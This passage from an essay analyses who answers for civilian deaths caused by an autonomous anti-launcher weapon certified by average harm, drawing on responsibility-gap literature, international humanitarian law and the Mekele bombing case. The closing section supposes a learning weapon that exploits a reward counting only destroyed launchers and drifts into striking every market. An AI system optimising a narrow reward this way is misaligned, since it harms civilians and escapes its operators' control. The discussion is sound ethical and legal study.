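A ministry that used these measures could issue a much more informative certificate. It might cover strikes on one type of launcher, by day, in orchards at least 500 metres from any road in use, with searches of up to ten minutes and one strike each. It would give the range of expected harm under those conditions, the rate at which the weapon mistook other vehicles for launchers, and the share of recall orders that worked. A commander could compare each condition with the area in front of them. They would have to check any track through the orchard, because the certificate would no longer apply if families had started using it to leave the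 town that morning.

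## Who answers for harm within the certified limit

An army should expect some civilian deaths even with a narrower certificate, and many with the original one. The policy that always strikes meets the limit of 0.1, and over 1,000 missions it kills about 95 civilians, 50 of them in about ten market strikes. Anyone who has seen the results for each scene can foresee those totals, but nobody can tell in advance which missions will hit a market. If relatives of people killed in a market strike ask who is responsible, the engineers can reply that the weapon met its limit, the testing body that its figures were correct, and the commander that the weapon had official approval.

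### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines in general will cause harm for which nobody is responsible. The argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns while it operates changes its own rules, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control what it will do.
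3. It would therefore be unjust to hold either of them responsible for its errors.
4. Society will not give up such machines, so harm of this kind will become more common.

Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. Even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, Matthias says, that would not rule out errors, and so is not a "useful answer to the responsibility question".

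The remark about lifts applies directly to a certificate based on an average. The second step fits the launcher weapon less well, because its engineers froze the policy before testing it. They may still be unable to explain why the weapon struck a particular lorry. Although the commander did not choose the lorry, he or she chose the search area, the hour and whether anyone would watch the flight. That is enough control to make the commander responsible if those choices were bad.

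Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that, morally, a just war can be fought only if someone can justly be held responsible for the people killed, civilians in particular. Otherwise, he says, we treat our enemies like vermin. He imagines an intelligent aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Its programmers are to blame only if they were negligent, since they could not predict what it would learn. The commander did not control its decision. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. An army could hold the commander responsible anyway, but Sparrow thinks this would be unfair and concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

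Sparrow's argument depends on the machine having something like its own beliefs and goals. He compares it to a child soldier, who is too independent for an adult to control but not mature enough to bear responsibility. He accepts that an officer who fires artillery is responsible if a shell lands off target, and he regards the autonomous weapons of his time as similar to other long-range weapons. The launcher weapon has a fixed policy and a goal that its designers set. It is like artillery by Sparrow's test, so whoever decided to send it is responsible.

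Sparrow also says that manufacturers who disclose a weapon's limitations pass responsibility for them to the people who use it anyway. The certificate is a poor disclosure of this kind, because a commander who reads that the weapon causes an average of 0.095 deaths per mission does not learn that a market strike kills five people on average. A testing body that knew this and published only the overall average can hardly claim to have passed on responsibility for this limitation.

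### Responsibility for sending the weapon

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept Sparrow's comparison of robots with child soldiers but deny that nobody is responsible when such children kill. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and made them fight. Kony and his adult lieutenants are plainly responsible for the children's killings, although they did not control each child's every act. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who is only nearly competent to do it, such as by handing a learner driver the car keys and staying at home. Simpson and Müller conclude that the generals and politicians who send a nearly autonomous robot to war are responsible for its unjust killings.

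Several other writers deny that autonomous weapons change much about responsibility for harm. Müller, in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, claims that they would even make it easier to hold people accountable for war crimes. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus surveys the ethical objections and finds that some fail to distinguish autonomous weapons from established ones. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from an American defence institute in Hawaii, places AI in a long line of weapons, from artillery to strategic bombing, that have distanced the people who use force from those who suffer it. The chapter argues that AI speeds up this trend without altering the moral structure of war.

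Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) is less confident. It argues that military AI hides both the perpetrator and how the decision to kill was made, which leaves victims without a remedy. This is a serious practical problem, but an investigator who can't explain why the software mistook a lorry for a launcher may still be able to find out who drew the search area across the road. For that, the army needs to keep records of its decisions as well as the weapon's sensor data.

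### Bridges, drugs and tolerated failures

Simpson and Müller think that some killings by robots would be nobody's fault, and their argument is the best philosophical defence of a certified limit. They begin with the example of a bridge, which its engineer must build to a required degree of reliability that they call the tolerance level. The level might specify vehicles of up to five tons, temperatures between −20 and 50 °C and a life of 100 years. If the bridge collapses because someone drives a seven-ton truck onto it, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But suppose it collapses and kills people in rain so heavy that it is expected only once in 300 years. Making the bridge strong enough to survive would have used resources that could do more good elsewhere. The deaths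 are tragic, but possibly nobody is responsible for them.

In their terms, the flood lies outside the tolerance level because nobody had to build for it. In the launcher case, the deaths within the certified limit correspond to the flood, because nobody had to prevent them.

Their second example is Mefloquine, a malaria drug that can cause hallucinations. Suppose that no more than one patient in 1,000 ought to suffer them. Only the rate among many patients, not a single case, can show whether the drug meets that standard. The company that sells it is responsible for the harm in one sense, because it knows the drug can do damage, and it may owe compensation. But the company is not blameworthy if the drug is valuable overall and meets the standard.

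Simpson and Müller divide responsibility for robots in the same way. Public authorities must set the tolerance level, engineers must build to it, and commanders must keep to the conditions it assumes. If everyone does so, they argue, nobody is to blame for the remaining mistakes, even if the robots attack, say, one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) draws on this account and argues that spreading responsibility among operators, contractors and others is a benefit, since young soldiers now carry much of the moral burden of war, though the relatives of those killed may see less benefit in it.

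The drug comparison also shows why a licence is not enough. Mefloquine is riskier for people with a history of mental illness, so a doctor has to ask about that before prescribing it, even though the rate of one in 1,000 is a good reason to license the drug. In the same way, a commander has to ask where the markets are before sending the launcher weapon towards a town.

Simpson and Müller require the tolerance level officials choose to meet two conditions. The weapons must expose the enemy's non-combatants to less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. The second condition presumably means the lowest risk at which the weapon can still do its job, since taken literally it would require a weapon that never fires.

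Simpson and Müller base this on a principle from the philosopher James Lenman, who says that people who impose risks must take precautions for the safety of each person affected, and must be able to justify those precautions to each of them. Suppose 20 million people each face a one in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 are expected to die. One policy halves everyone's risk, and 20 die. Another cuts the risk for 19 million people to one in 19 million but raises it to one in 100,000 for the other million. Then 11 die, but the million could reasonably object that others were made safer by putting them in more danger. Simpson and Müller think robots would be more like a third policy, which removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest. The army's own soldiers would be out of danger, the enemy's civilians would be safer than before, and nobody would be worse off.

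An average harm limit does not ensure this. The table covers 1,000 missions, using the figures from the earlier comparison with a crewed drone. In the last column, the army sends the crewed drone wherever it expects people nearby and the autonomous weapon everywhere else.

| Scene | Deaths, crewed drone only | Deaths, autonomous weapon only | Deaths, both weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 90 | 0 | 0 |
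| Village edges | 36 | 45 | 36 |
| Markets | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 136 | 95 | 46 |

Replacing the crewed drone with the autonomous weapon saves 41 lives overall, so it passes the first condition if we look only at the total. But deaths in markets rise from 10 to 50, so for market traders the change resembles the policy that makes a million people less safe for the benefit of the rest. The autonomous weapon would lower everyone's risk if everyone were equally likely to be in each place, but few people live like that. If the army can tell beforehand which areas have people in them, using both weapons would halve the deaths, so the autonomous weapon alone would also fail the second condition.

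The bridge comparison is also weak because a flood is an accident, whereas the market strikes follow from the policy. In the three-scene example, the weapon identifies every launcher correctly and kills the people beside it because its training gave too little weight to their deaths. Simpson and Müller mainly discuss robots that attack the wrong targets by mistake, so their argument applies better to the family in the lorry than to the people in the market, whose deaths involved no malfunction.

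*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticises opponents of these weapons for treating reliability as a simple measure, a criticism that applies equally to a ministry that relies on one average. Simpson and Müller define the tolerance level as the reliability that morality requires, but a ministry can certify a weapon to any figure it likes. If the official standard is too lax and an engineer could not be expected to know this, Simpson and Müller hold the public responsible for the resulting deaths. The launcher weapon's engineers could therefore be innocent while the ministry that chose the limit is at fault.

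### If the certificate satisfies the duty

Suppose that relying on the certificate alone satisfied the duty of precautions. A responsibility gap would then exist only if killing the family in the lorry was wrongful, and the law does not treat every mistaken killing as wrongful.

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, imagines a military base with an automatic defence system. Villagers flee towards it at night, carrying machetes for protection from the fighters pursuing them, and the system classifies them as attackers. In one version, human sentries confirm the threat and the commander authorises fire. If no further checks were feasible and the mistake was honest and reasonable, Pacholska thinks it defensible to say that nobody broke the law. Some scholars disagree because they think the ban on attacking civilians makes no exception for mistakes.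 In the other version, the system fires without confirmation. Pacholska finds a clear breach there, because the army did not do everything feasible to verify the target.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that human soldiers already make such mistakes. A soldier does not commit a war crime by attacking a vehicle he genuinely believes is an enemy tank, or when a normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller thinks autonomous weapons would be a concern only if they caused more deaths that no one answers for than human soldiers do, and he expects them to make fewer mistakes.

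Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that the accountability gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable. She doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison, since armies keep much of the evidence secret and statistics on human error are lacking. States have not agreed what error rate would make a weapon unacceptable, or even whether 50 or 70 per cent would. She also quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in an air strike can blame somebody else's estimate, threshold or intelligence. If the certificate satisfied the duty, such excuses would be much stronger, because the engineers, the testers and the commander could each truthfully say they had done what was required.

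No one would then be at fault for some of the deaths. If the weapon destroys an important launcher at the edge of a village, with half an expected death, the strike may well be lawful if no further precaution was feasible. But five expected deaths may be excessive if the same launcher is in a market. The commander expected only 0.095 deaths at activation, and no person judged the attack again when the weapon found the launcher in the market. The strike would be excessive on the facts at that moment, although no one had expected that much harm.

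That would be a gap in responsibility. It would come from accepting the certificate as sufficient, not from the technology, because the commander could have asked about markets. This is a reason not to accept the certificate as sufficient, but not a decisive one, since the law already tolerates some deaths for which nobody answers.

### If the certificate does not satisfy the duty

A commander who could have done more but relied on the certificate alone has breached the duty of precautions and must answer for it. This may seem harsh when the commander trusted an official finding about software that nobody fully understands. Pacholska thinks it would be unfair to try a commander in a military court if the weapon was hard to understand, had passed its legal review, and was used in conditions like those of its tests in every relevant respect, but still malfunctioned.

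Her conditions exclude many uses of the launcher weapon. Suppose two commanders each have an idle drone that could photograph the road in ten minutes, and neither sends it. The first commander's weapon hits a launcher, and the second's kills the family in the lorry. Both could have sent their drones, but neither controlled the difference in outcome. They breached the duty equally, and understanding the software wouldn't have changed either decision. It's fair to blame both for not sending the drone, but unfair to treat the second commander as if they had chosen to kill the family.

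If an army wrongly teaches its officers that a certified weapon needs no further checks, or orders a launch before anyone has time to look at the road, much of the responsibility should shift from the commander to the people who wrote that doctrine or gave that order. Bo warns that investigators may miss this. In some aviation accidents, people still blamed the pilot even as automated systems took over control of the flight. The commander who activated the weapon will also be easier to find than the official who decided, years earlier, to certify it by the average harm it causes civilians.

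### Foreseeing a rate of deaths

Whether a person could foresee the market strikes depends on how many missions they were responsible for. The table is based on the original mix of scenes and a policy that always strikes.

| Responsible for | Chance of at least one market strike | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mission | 1% | 0.095 |
| 10 missions | 10% | 0.95 |
| 100 missions | 63% | 9.5 |
| 1,000 missions | Over 99.99% | 95 |

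If an army divided the 1,000 missions among 100 commanders, each would have about a one in ten chance of ever causing a market strike. The ministry would still be practically certain that some would happen. Dividing the missions would change what each commander could foresee, but it wouldn't reduce the harm to civilians.

Whether someone is to blame for deaths they could foresee depends on whether they could reasonably have prevented them. A highway authority that opens a busy road knows that people will die on it, but we don't usually blame the authority if the road is reasonably safe. We do blame it if it knew about a dangerous bend and didn't put up a cheap barrier.

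For the market strikes, a ceiling on expected deaths would have saved about 50 people over 1,000 missions and left ten launchers intact. Unless those ten were unusually dangerous, the ministry that could have required the ceiling deserves most of the blame. The testing body shares the blame if it knew about the pattern and reported only the average. The 45 deaths at village edges are harder to judge because those strikes destroyed 90 launchers, and many of the strikes may have been proportionate.

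An individual commander has less to answer for, but still bears some responsibility. If moving the boundary of the search area would remove the one per cent risk of a market strike with little drawback, the commander should move it. A commander whose reports place two launchers in ten beside markets is taking a 20 per cent risk, whatever the long-run rate is.

### Criminal responsibility

Moral blame does not always lead to a criminal conviction. A breach of the duty of precautions is not in itself a war crime under either Additional Protocol I or the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC). A prosecutor would have to prove a different offence, such as directing an attack at civilians or launching one knowing it will cause excessive civilian harm.

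Article 85 of the Protocol requires the offender to act "wilfully". In *Galić*, the Yugoslavia tribunal read this to include recklessness but not mere negligence. A commander who read that families were using the road and sent the weapon anyway might be reckless, but one who read only the certificate was probably negligent and so would not meet the Article 85 requirement.

The Rome Statute is stricter about the offender's state of mind, normally requiring intent and knowledge (Article 30). According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), this excludes a person who foresees possible harm and accepts the risk, and the ICC confirmed this narrow reading in the *Katanga* case. Jain (2021) writes in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* that, as a result, there may be no human with the state of mind the crime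 requires when an algorithm carries out the conduct or a person relies on one.

Knowledge under Article 30 includes awareness that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events. The ministry knows that some market strikes will occur, but the crime requires knowledge about a particular attack, and the commander who launches one knows only of a one per cent chance. If an army called the whole campaign one attack in order to rely on the average, it would remove this obstacle to prosecution, because its leaders would know that the attack would kill about 95 civilians. A prosecutor would still have to show that these deaths were clearly excessive compared with what the campaign would achieve.

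*Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), by Marta Bo of the Asser Institute, examines whether courts could use a lower standard. According to the institute's summary, even a test of whether a person accepted a foreseen risk would often be too demanding, because working with autonomous systems changes what people know when they make decisions. In her 2025 article, Bo nevertheless expects the law to move towards a test of whether the user could foresee and understand the risk. Under such a test, a certificate with separate results for markets could become evidence against a commander who ignored it. Bo found no prosecutions so far for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or other AI-enabled targeting systems.

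A prosecutor must also identify a criminal act. Gaeta, in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, examines whether the law can treat a strike by an intelligent weapon as a person's act. In a passage Bo quotes, she suggests that officials involved in reviewing a new weapon could be criminally responsible for a serious failure to determine that it is illegal. This reasoning might apply to an official who certified the launcher weapon, but only if the duty to review weapons binds individuals as well as States.

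A commander might also be charged for failing to stop the weapon. According to the Asser Institute, an article by Bo considers a weapon that is meant to attack a tank but goes after a bus full of civilians while somebody could stop it. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) points out that a crime seems to be punishable by omission only if it requires a result. The Protocol's offences require death or serious injury, whereas the Rome Statute's offences punish the conduct of attacking. A commander who watched the launcher weapon approach the lorry and did nothing would therefore be easier to charge under the Protocol's definition.

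Command responsibility makes commanders answer for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent or punish, but scholars disagree about whether it can cover autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) argue that a person's control over an autonomous weapon resembles a commander's control over soldiers. In *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, Spadaro (2023) replies that commanders can replace, withdraw or restrict any weapon, including a rifle, and this does not make the weapon a subordinate. Commanders can discipline soldiers and appeal to their common sense, but they cannot do either with a machine.

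Spadaro's other objection is harder to avoid. Superior responsibility requires a punishable subordinate who has committed a complete crime, including its mental element. The launcher weapon cannot commit such a crime. Treating the commander who activated it as a general's subordinate does not help if that commander was only negligent and therefore committed no war crime. She still finds the doctrine useful for working out what superiors must do to prevent crimes when their forces use these weapons.

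### State responsibility and the bombing of Mekele

SIPRI (2022) treats State responsibility and individual criminal responsibility as the two main legal routes. Pacholska explains that a State is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The offender's state of mind does not matter unless the rule makes it relevant. A commander is an organ of the State, so the State answers for the commander's breach of the duty of precautions even if the commander disobeyed orders. Gaeta calls the attribution to States "unquestionable" and warns that denying it would make it almost impossible to establish their violations of IHL in combat.

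A case from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia shows who answers for harm when nobody can explain an attack. On 5 June 1998 Eritrea sent four aircraft, one after another, to attack Mekele airport and its defences. The third and fourth dropped cluster bombs on a residential area around the Ayder School, about seven kilometres from the airport. Ethiopia said the bombs killed 53 civilians, including 12 schoolchildren, and wounded 185, and it accused Eritrea of targeting the neighbourhood deliberately.

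The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission rejected that accusation in its *Partial Award* of 2004, since Eritrea had every reason to concentrate its few aircraft on the airport. The Commission could not determine why the bombs had gone astray, though it considered wrong data in the aiming computers, an early release and a pilot who aimed at the smoke from the previous strike. It accepted that Eritrea had to use inexperienced crews, but still found Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions and for the resulting deaths, injuries and damage.

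Two of the three bombing runs had missed by a wide margin, which the commission took as a sign that essential care was lacking. It also considered that the deputy commander of the air force later questioned only one of the two pilots, and that nobody inspected the aircraft or their computers. Because Eritrea withheld the pilots' evidence and identities, the commission was entitled to draw conclusions against Eritrea.

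The award is encouraging for anyone who worries about opaque weapons, because the commission could establish a breach of precautions without identifying a guilty person or the technical cause. By the same reasoning, a State could not escape responsibility for the lorry merely because its engineers cannot explain the software's mistake, particularly if the State deleted or withheld the images. The comparison weakens if the State hands over everything and the cause remains unknown. A tribunal would then have no withheld evidence from which to draw conclusions, and would have to look at the commander's choices before and during the flight.

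A low failure rate in thousands of trials indicates care in choosing the weapon, and a defender of the certificate could contrast it with the two misses in three that indicated carelessness. But the commission drew its inference from the attacks it was judging and from what Eritrea did afterwards, and a certificate issued before the flight would cover neither.

State responsibility would not fill the gap if the certificate satisfied the duty. Without a breach of some rule, the State has committed no wrong, and any payment to the family would be voluntary. States could agree to pay for all civilian deaths from their autonomous weapons regardless of fault. Pacholska notes that international law has no such general rule for objects belonging to a State, though it has special rules for some, such as objects in space. Simpson and Müller see an advantage in strict legal liability even where nobody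 deserves blame, because it could give armies a strong incentive to reduce unjust deaths. Strict liability would make the ministry pay for the market deaths that the launcher weapon's average harm limit permits.

### When the weapon keeps learning

Matthias's argument is much stronger if the weapon's policy keeps changing after certification. A weapon that learns by trial and error in combat has to make some of its errors there, and its designers can't prevent them all without stopping it from learning.

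Suppose engineers field a version of the launcher weapon that spares markets except for experimental strikes in one market out of 20. Over 1,000 missions, those experiments alone would kill 2.5 people on average. If the weapon's reward counts only destroyed launchers, it will also learn that striking in markets increases its reward. It could soon strike in every market, as the earlier policy did, without anyone having decided that it should.

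The designers and commanders would have less control over any particular strike, but they would have known this when they allowed the weapon to keep learning. Simpson and Müller's example of the learner driver applies here. A driving test shows that the person who passed it can drive, and a weapon that has rewritten its policy is more like a different person with the same licence. Whoever sends it out without a new test has taken an unnecessary risk, and is responsible for taking it even if they could not predict which lorry the weapon would hit.

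The philosopher Seumas Miller argues that using self-learning weapons is not always wrong, even though they are unpredictable, provided that armies restrict the conditions of use. Over open sea with no civilian ships in reach, for example, unexpected behaviour might endanger only the enemy. On a road with families on it, a commander could not reliably forecast the harm.

Pacholska proposes a change in the law for weapons that can alter their own rules beyond the framework people set for them, though she doubts that armies will ever field one. The law could treat such a weapon as an agent of the State, without making it a person or assigning it any blame. Its conduct, including any behavior it learned after its last test, would then count as the State's own, and a tribunal would not first have to find a commander at fault.
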